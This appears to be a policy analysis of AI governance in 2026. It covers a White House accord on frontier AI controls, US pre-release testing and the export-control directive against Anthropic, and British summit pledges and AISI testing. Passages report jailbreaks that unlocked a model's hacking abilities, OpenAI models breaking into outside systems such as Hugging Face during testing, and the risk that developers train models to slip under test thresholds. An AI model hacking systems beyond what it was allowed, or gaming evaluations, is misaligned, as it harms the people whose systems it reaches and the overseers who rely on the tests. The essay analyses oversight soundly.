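Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, came up with the accord. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, first reported that it grew out of a conversation Zuckerberg had the week before at a state dinner for Chinese president Xi Jinping. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, identifies the other person as Johnson, who was sitting next to Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and sent round a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Huang helped gather support among the guests. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and administration officials had also helped shape the text.

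These accounts rest on unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two news outlets separately reported much the same version. If it is right, the regulated industry went beyond consultation by writing the first draft of its own obligations, to which the president added his signature. The European carmakers also wrote their own promise, but officials rejected the opening offer and stated the weakest number they would accept. None of the accounts of the 2026 accord describes a government demand that the companies resisted.

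The title, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, reflects Trump's preferred name for AI. On the same day he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) sets out. The text is short, at under 400 words by the count in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). It commits each company that trains and deploys frontier models to four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

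1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. The areas to watch include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and the company must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls are working and that somebody fixes any problems.
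3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent body makes its own assessment of whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent board committee.** A group of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and sees that the company deals with what they find.

The first layer covers a gap in the 2023 list, which concentrated on testing models before release. Several of the 2026 accidents happened while companies were still testing their models, so earlier monitoring makes sense. The fourth layer is a committee that hears directly from the safety staff, so it might catch a warning that executives ignore. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (relayed in Basu 2026, *Trump's AI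 "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

A committee's power will depend on who controls the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so even formally independent directors owe their seats to him.

### Who signed and what each side gave

Trump signed alongside Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies, both among the first seven signatories in 2023, did not sign. Of the sixteen companies on the 2023 list, only Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the new pledge.

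The shorter list of signatories is partly an improvement. Firms like Adobe and Salesforce had little reason to promise frontier safeguards, and Wang and colleagues had asked for pledges that fit the companies making them. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon is harder to justify, because both develop AI models and rent out much of the computing power that other developers use. No union, consumer body or public interest group signed either, so the accord includes no group that could balance the companies' influence.

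The six companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This is the closest either pledge comes to private interest government. But each executive signed only for his own company, and the group cannot discipline a member who ignores the standards. It has even less power over Microsoft and Amazon.

Trump gave up his main leverage over the companies before the lunch began. He said that morning that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, and he refused to support calls for guardrails, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The White House would therefore have given the companies the same latitude if they had signed nothing. The companies may have cared more about Congress and voters. Politicians who opposed a law could cite the accord, a few weeks before an election in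 which many Americans were worried about AI.

The companies also promised little that was new. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form or had promised them before. Trump added that the executives had agreed to ease local opposition to data centres by giving more money to schools or reducing energy costs. This may have mattered as much to him as the safety promises, since objections to data centres had spread across both parties.

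### "Morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. He also described it as "almost like a constitution", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would monitor it and said he would choose someone to oversee it after consulting the industry. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

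The 2026 signatories said only two things about future law: that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and that they would follow the steps regardless. The companies that made pledges in 2023 had expected regulations to replace their promises. The 2026 wording presents a law as optional and suggests that it would contain the same four layers, which the industry had drafted. A developer could support such a law without accepting a duty of care or a government power to block its models. The four layers do not include government testing before release, which Trump had addressed in an executive order in June 2026.

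The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies and the White House announced the first dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for its technical controls |
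| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls, and try to have independent directors meet to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

The dates improve on the 2023 pledges, because a journalist can ask each company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor. They also show that the task force kept working on the accord after the ceremony. As of 6 December, none of the deadlines had arrived.

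The government also benefited from the meeting. AI companies had recently made discoveries that raised doubts about the security of cryptography. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the officials and the companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that the discoveries did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be correct. By repeating it, the firms with the most expertise lent their authority to an official reassurance, as firms typically do in a corporatist bargain.

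### What the dates leave open

The signatories have not defined who counts as an auditor. The accord's term, "auditor or evaluator", could cover a large accounting firm, a specialist laboratory or a small consultancy that depends on one client. In financial auditing, a public board registers the firms that audit listed companies and inspects their work. The accord created no such board, and each developer will choose its own auditor.

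The auditor's task is also narrow. It will assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer's control is to have staff read one in every thousand records of what a model did during training, an auditor could confirm that they read that many and pass the control, even if a dangerous action would almost certainly be in a record they didn't read. The minimum standards due in January might rule out controls this weak, but those standards are also internal, and the companies will hire their auditors a month before the standards have to be in place.

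The auditors have no deadline, and the published terms don't require companies to release the auditors' findings. If the reports go only to the board committee, outsiders, much like Wang and colleagues with the 2023 list, will be able to count announcements but not judge the controls. The government might learn more in private, as the Imperial Insurance Office did from the German insurers, but that office could refuse a premium scale it disliked.

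The terms also set no penalty for a breach. Existing law may help, because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can sue companies for deceptive public statements. A company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor might be at risk, but a claim to have "robust" controls would be much harder to disprove.

### How the signatories and critics read it

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership. Basu read this as declaring the work done. Amodei signed the same document but called it only "a start". He told reporters that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion. Zuckerberg also called the accord a start, so we can't tell from that description how much regulation a signatory would accept. But an accord that Sacks and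 Amodei could both sign had to leave open whether to legislate.

Independent experts were divided. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia, a computer scientist, was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing. He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improved.

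Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made the broadest criticism, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions. This resembles Olson's point about narrow groups. None of the four layers changes who bears those consequences. A company that stopped to fix a serious problem found by its auditor would still fall behind its rivals.

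OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "pacing" its progress. The halt shows that companies do sometimes stop, which is some evidence against the bleakest view of the race, but it is not evidence for the accord, which did not yet exist.

Pressure from Congress may soon increase. Three days after the signing, Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, the same month as the accord's second set of deadlines. Any law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. But the new majority can call executives to public hearings and ask what their auditors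 found, which gives the companies a stronger reason to meet the deadlines than anything in the accord.

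## Pre-release testing in the United States

The White House accord of September 2026 leaves safety checks to the developers and to auditors they choose. Since 2024 the US government has also tested some models itself before release, under voluntary agreements. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models it had just launched. After that, developers had a strong reason to cooperate with testing, though it was still formally voluntary. But the government keeps secret the standard that a model has to meet.

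### Agreements to test models

The US AI Safety Institute signed the first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return.

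The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. A company that stopped sharing its models would have broken no law, and the institute had no power to delay a release. The companies were under some political pressure, though. *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) notes that they signed amid a push for regulation that included a controversial bill in California. The governor vetoed the bill a month later and the agreements survived, so the companies presumably saw other benefits in them.

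In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The administration renegotiated the existing agreements to match its AI policy. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

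The agreements let the government learn what a model can do before criminals or foreign governments can use it. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so evaluators can measure the model's abilities as well as whether it refuses requests. Experts from across the government can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified settings.

The companies get feedback from specialists in threats that a private laboratory cannot easily study, and they deal with a single office. They can also cite the tests in public, as Anthropic did when officials questioned the safeguards on one of its models.

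CAISI does not approve models, and it cannot demand one, order a company to fix it or stop a launch. It relies on what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements". It could probably put the most pressure on a developer by publishing a critical report. Officials soon told it to pause public reports on its reviews while the administration implemented a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources.

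### Executive Order 14409

Trump had planned to sign that order in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he cancelled the event. He told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. The delay reportedly followed calls to Trump from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

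The rejected draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other partners received it. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the signed version allowed up to 30, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. The industry therefore probably won a large concession before any company had to decide whether to take part.

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to set up the following process within 60 days:

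1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on falls into this category.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
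4. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The 30 days cover only the time before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another two weeks, the public would get the model 44 days after the government.

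The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models. This only stops officials from using the order itself to require a licence. It doesn't affect their powers under other laws, one of which the Commerce Department used ten days later.

The order set no penalty for companies that do not take part, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warn that they may be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts, federal cybersecurity resources or a place among the trusted partners. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates a substantial review apparatus.

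The order also shifted the lead role in pre-release testing away from CAISI, which NIST had described in May as the industry's main point of contact in the government. The order does not mention CAISI, gives NIST's director only a consulting role and leaves the main decision to an intelligence agency.

### The directive against Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking, and gave a limited group access to a related model, Mythos 5. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

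Officials said they acted because experts at Amazon had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, and a source familiar with the calls said the company had dismissed the government's first concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this, saying officials gave no details in their first call and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

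Anthropic replied publicly the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the reported technique essentially meant asking the model to read particular code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. It added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases.

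The government and Anthropic disagreed about the central question of how much the jailbreak unlocked. The government did not publish its evidence, and the officials who described it were anonymous. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing the problem down. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and it was judging a report that it believed, but did not know, to be the basis for the directive. Even if Anthropic was right about that report, it may have been wrong about what had worried the government.

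Amazon's role is also hard to interpret because it is a large investor in Anthropic and sells access to Anthropic's models, but develops competing models. It told Fox Business only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic test Fable's safeguards by attacking them for thousands of hours in total. Multiple sources told Fox Business that officials had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. If so, the first company to go through the voluntary process was forced to withdraw its model three days after launch. Taking part evidently did not assure a developer that the government was satisfied.

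### Whether the directive was legal

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department regularly sends such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about sales to China. But it had never issued one this broad, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

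The letter cited two sources of authority, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A 2018 statute lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

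Mayer Brown found little precedent for using either in this way. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. A 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power. And a regulation aimed at particular countries' intelligence services does not obviously justify a ban on every foreigner.

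Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada soon sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

The sanction was largely effective in practice despite its weak legal grounds. Anthropic complied the same day, and a court case could easily have outlasted the controls. A developer under such controls loses customers every day, so it has a strong reason to settle even if it expects to win in court.

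### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and deal with security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
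- report malicious activity to the government

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed.

This is the clearest exchange so far between the US government and an AI developer. Anthropic provided information and promised future cooperation, and both sides knew what might follow a breach. The signatories of the September accord face no similar consequences for a breach.

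The bargain was also very one-sided, because the government offered Anthropic access to a market that the company had already had until 12 June. Governments in the European cases had offered tax cuts or held back a law, but the US government took access away and then returned it on conditions. The phrase about changed circumstances would let the government act again even if Anthropic kept every promise.

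Lutnick said publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). His statement gave other developers little idea of how to avoid the same treatment.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still under export controls. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capabilities.

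OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it released the most powerful version, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*). News outlets described the partners as approved by the government, but OpenAI said only that it had "shared" their participation with the government. It is therefore unclear whether officials could have rejected a customer.

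In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said it did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default, because such a process kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. The company called the restriction a short-term step and the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. The full launch came on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

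No law required OpenAI to wait, and neither side reported a threat. But the government had just taken a rival's models off the market, and Lutnick, who had signed the directive removing them, spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI could have refused to wait, but it would have been taking a serious commercial risk.

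The directive may not fully explain OpenAI's cooperation. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost access to its models. OpenAI also had safety reasons for a gradual launch. It rated Sol below its own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity but said benchmarks could not capture every way people might use the model. The directive probably had more effect on how readily OpenAI agreed to a delay than on its decision to work with officials.

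### A framework that companies could read but not keep

The June order had told officials to turn these improvised arrangements into a framework by 1 August. A White House official said they met the deadline. Before then, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

On 4 August the White House presented the finished text of its AI model evaluation framework to a selected group of companies. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Nvidia mainly sells chips but also supports open models, whose weights anyone can download. Semafor reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not seen details of the final version before the meeting.

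The White House did not let the guests scan or photograph the document. They have since been working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September. Public knowledge of the document comes from attendees and people who spoke to them. The table draws on that article, Axios' earlier *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026).

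| Subject | Reported terms | What remained unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What counts as state of the art, or as a national security risk |
| Open models | Outside the framework, which does not restrict them after release | Whether their developers could submit them anyway |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before release, with models as close as possible to the public version | How a company starts the process |
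| Security | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | How far a developer's own staff could go on using the model |
| Reviewers | Officials from various parts of the administration | Who has access to the model |
| Trusted partners | Early access to covered models | Who they are, and whether foreign governments qualify |
| Accidents | No process for public reporting | Whether companies must report to the government |

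One of Axios' sources summed up the government's definition of a covered model as telling companies they would know one when they were making it. This might work for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose newest models are obviously among the best in the world. It is much less useful to a company just behind them, which has to guess whether officials expect to hear from it.

Testing a nearly finished model shows what customers will get, but it leaves little time to fix serious problems. It can also miss accidents during development. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when AI agents were taking part in tests of an unreleased model. A review just before launch would probably have come too late to prevent it.

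The lack of public incident reporting leaves the same gap. No federal law defines an AI incident or specifies how long an investigation should take or who should carry it out, and Axios found that existing state laws did not cover what happened at Hugging Face. The companies that edited the draft had little reason to ask for a reporting rule, since they would have had to report on themselves. Their edits are also secret, so nobody outside the process knows whether they opposed one.

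### Smaller developers and the coalition letter

Smaller developers worried that the framework would favour the companies that the White House had briefed. Some developers of open models told Nolan that they might lose business to "government-approved" closed models if customers came to see review as a mark of approval. Semafor pointed out that companies left out of the briefings would also have to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to join.

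Excluding open models could also help their developers, who avoid a delay of up to 30 days. But the exclusion is a drawback for safety, because some of the models that most worry US officials are Chinese open models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The framework probably could not have covered these models anyway, since Chinese companies have little to gain from a voluntary American review and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

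Critics from across the political spectrum objected to the arrangement. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) criticised the use of a hidden evaluation whose reasoning outsiders cannot examine. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country could not regulate its most important technology through "secret, voluntary rules". Lori Trahan, a member of Congress and co-sponsor of a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, argued that oversight belonged in a civilian agency that people could see and question.

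On 9 September, 28 organisations led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework (ARI 2026). The signatories included Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government, the left-leaning Center for American Progress, and consumer groups.

They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could distort the market, enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. They also argued that Congress needed to see the framework while it was working on its own AI legislation.

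The letter contains no evidence of capture, which would have been hard to find without the text of the rules. But it shows that the talks did not include consumer groups and civil liberties organisations, which could have been a counterweight to the developers. These groups were still asking to read the rules a month after the companies had discussed them with officials. Apart from the government, nobody at the August meeting is known to have represented the people whom an unsafe model might harm.

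### The case for confidentiality

The White House gave little explanation for keeping the framework private. An official told Axios that the government would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Some of the testing has to be secret. If the NSA published its cyber tests, foreign governments would learn which kinds of attack it worried about and how well it could measure them. Developers could also train their models to score below the threshold without making them less dangerous. Companies would be reluctant to hand over unreleased models, sometimes with the safeguards removed, if rivals might learn the results. The June order requires protection for this kind of information.

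Private talks may also be more honest, because a developer is more likely to admit a weakness to a few officials than in a public hearing. Officials can also change an unpublished procedure quickly when it works badly. The coalition conceded that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

These arguments support keeping the tests and results secret, but they are much weaker reasons to hide which agency runs a review, what happens when a model fails, or how a company becomes a trusted partner. Tax authorities, for example, publish the tax code while keeping secret what triggers an audit. The ban on photographs is even harder to defend because it prevents the companies expected to follow the framework from looking up what it requires.

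The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The day before, a White House official had told Axios that work with the industry to implement it was continuing, so it may not have been fully in use. The known government reviews of GPT-5.6 and Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber both took place before the framework was finished.

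By then OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk and so an obvious case for review. Because the rules were secret, outsiders could not check whether the release had followed them.

### A strong sanction without published criteria

The events of June 2026 suggest that American officials had a more powerful threat than any government in the European cases. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market in an afternoon, while the law that the European Commission threatened carmakers with would have taken years to pass. The American threat worked in the sense that both Anthropic and OpenAI did what officials asked.

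But this sanction, like the threat of law, is an incentive only if better behaviour makes it less likely. The carmakers and the German insurers knew what officials expected of them, whereas an AI developer in the summer of 2026 did not know how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government would act.

Suppose that losing a model for three weeks would cost a developer $500 million, and that the developer sees a 10 per cent chance of this. If officials applied a published test, repairing a known weakness might reduce the chance to 1 per cent, which would be worth $45 million to the company. If the company had to guess what officials care about, it might expect the same repair to reduce the chance only to 8 per cent, which would be worth $10 million. A $20 million repair would therefore make sense only with the published test. Without one, the company might do better to spend the money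 on its relations with officials.

Officials' account of the Anthropic case would encourage that conclusion. They complained about both the jailbreak and the company's attitude, and the senior official who spoke to Fox Business said the experience had damaged trust. Just Security said it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the decision was connected to the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon. That motive is unproven, but without published criteria, the government could not easily show that it would have treated another company the same way.

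Discretion has some advantages. Nobody yet has a reliable scale for how dangerous a jailbreak is, and any threshold written in 2024 would have been out of date by 2026. Not knowing where the limit lies could also make developers more careful, although it could equally make them less willing to tell officials about a flaw that might prevent a launch.

Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in a statute. Just Security, looking at the government's options, reached a similar view. It argued that unless the administration was willing to consider broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might be limited to private, one-off orders like the letter of 12 June.

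## Summit pledges and Britain's testing agreements

British ministers have relied on persuasion in dealing with AI developers. They have used no power comparable to the export controls the US government used in June 2026, when it wanted a model off the market. Since 2023 they have collected safety pledges at international summits, and they have got leading American companies to let a government laboratory, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), test some models before release. In 2024 a new government promised a law on the most powerful models but then put it off.

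### Bletchley and Seoul

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It produced the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union signed, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. No company signed it, but several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, separately agreed with a smaller group of governments that public bodies should test new models before release.

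This promise was not legally binding, and access came slowly. In April 2024 Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only large developer to have given the British testers anything like early access. But by the end of that year, AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

Sixteen companies made more detailed promises in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, along with Samsung, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu.ai. Neither White House pledge included a Chinese company.

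Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures and manages severe risks, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. This promise is stronger than anything in the White House pledges, which did not commit any company to stop developing or deploying a model.

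The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold. A developer might promise to stop if a model gave a novice "significant" help with a biological weapon, then decide for itself what counted as significant. Governments were supposed to limit this discretion. At Seoul they aimed to develop proposals on severe risks with companies, academics and civil society, for discussion before the next summit in France. The frameworks were due before the same summit, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

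### The February 2025 deadline

About ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework by the time the French summit opened in February 2025, though xAI's was only a draft. The British government last updated the list of signatories in its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 7 February, bringing the total to twenty.

The summit's hosts were more interested in investment than in putting public pressure on the companies that were late. President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of private money for AI in France. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes companies presenting their safety frameworks offsite, in hotels around Paris that participants had booked in a hurry. No company faced formal consequences for missing the deadline.

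Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris AI summit's closing declaration. The British government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

### How good the frameworks are

Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, when Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, assessed all of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They compared the text of each framework with risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, looking at how a company would identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how it would supervise the whole process.

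Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, 20 percentage points more than Anthropic. No company had fully adopted the practices that made up the other 46 per cent.

That last figure is a reason not to read the scores as ordinary exam marks. Aviation has had decades to develop its methods, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A framework is also only a written plan, and a company may take more or less care than it requires.

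A more serious finding is that many of the commitments were too vague for a reader to predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had done it. Wang and colleagues had a related problem with the 2023 White House pledge, where they could find no evidence of nearly half the steps that companies had promised to take. More evidence might not help with some of the Seoul frameworks, because they do not define what would count as breaking the promise. The European carmakers also missed their target, but it was specific enough for anyone to measure the shortfall in grams.

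### Testing and commercial agreements

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also signs commercial agreements with the developers whose models AISI tests. One is the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and Dario Amodei signed it on 13 February 2025, around the time the government changed AISI's name from the AI Safety Institute. The memorandum's main purpose was to explore how Claude could improve public services.

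After the general statement of intent, the department chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. Anthropic said the assistant would first help people find work and training.

In July 2025 the department signed the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), which aims for partnerships that "accelerate AI-driven economic growth". The two sides also planned to explore investment in data centres and to expand OpenAI's exchange of technical information with AISI, so the commercial and safety relationships partly overlap. Neither memorandum is legally binding.

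The table sets AISI's work with four companies, mostly as AISI lists it, beside their other dealings with the British government.

| Company | Testing and research with AISI | Commercial and public-sector relations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an early version of Opus 4.5 before release | Memorandum of February 2025, and the GOV.UK assistant |
| OpenAI | Tests of o1 and GPT-6.2 Astra before release | Memorandum of July 2025 on growth, public services and infrastructure |
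| Google DeepMind | Research memorandum of December 2025 | Partnership of December 2025 on science and public services |
| Microsoft | Agreement of May 2026 on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the resilience of society | Long-standing supplier of software to government |

In the testing arrangements, a developer gives AISI early access to a model, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. In return, the developer gets free work from a large team of specialists, who can consult the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) says AISI helps companies fix vulnerabilities before many people use their systems. In the commercial agreements, the developer offers technology and perhaps investment, and gains a prominent customer and easier access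 to ministers.

The government has published the two memoranda on AI opportunities, and AISI publishes many of its findings, but the government has not published the terms on which AISI receives models. Outsiders therefore do not know how early a company must hand over a model, whether it can comment on the results before AISI publishes them, or what happens if it stops cooperating. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes general trends from research into more than 30 systems, so it is of little use for checking whether a particular model was tested.

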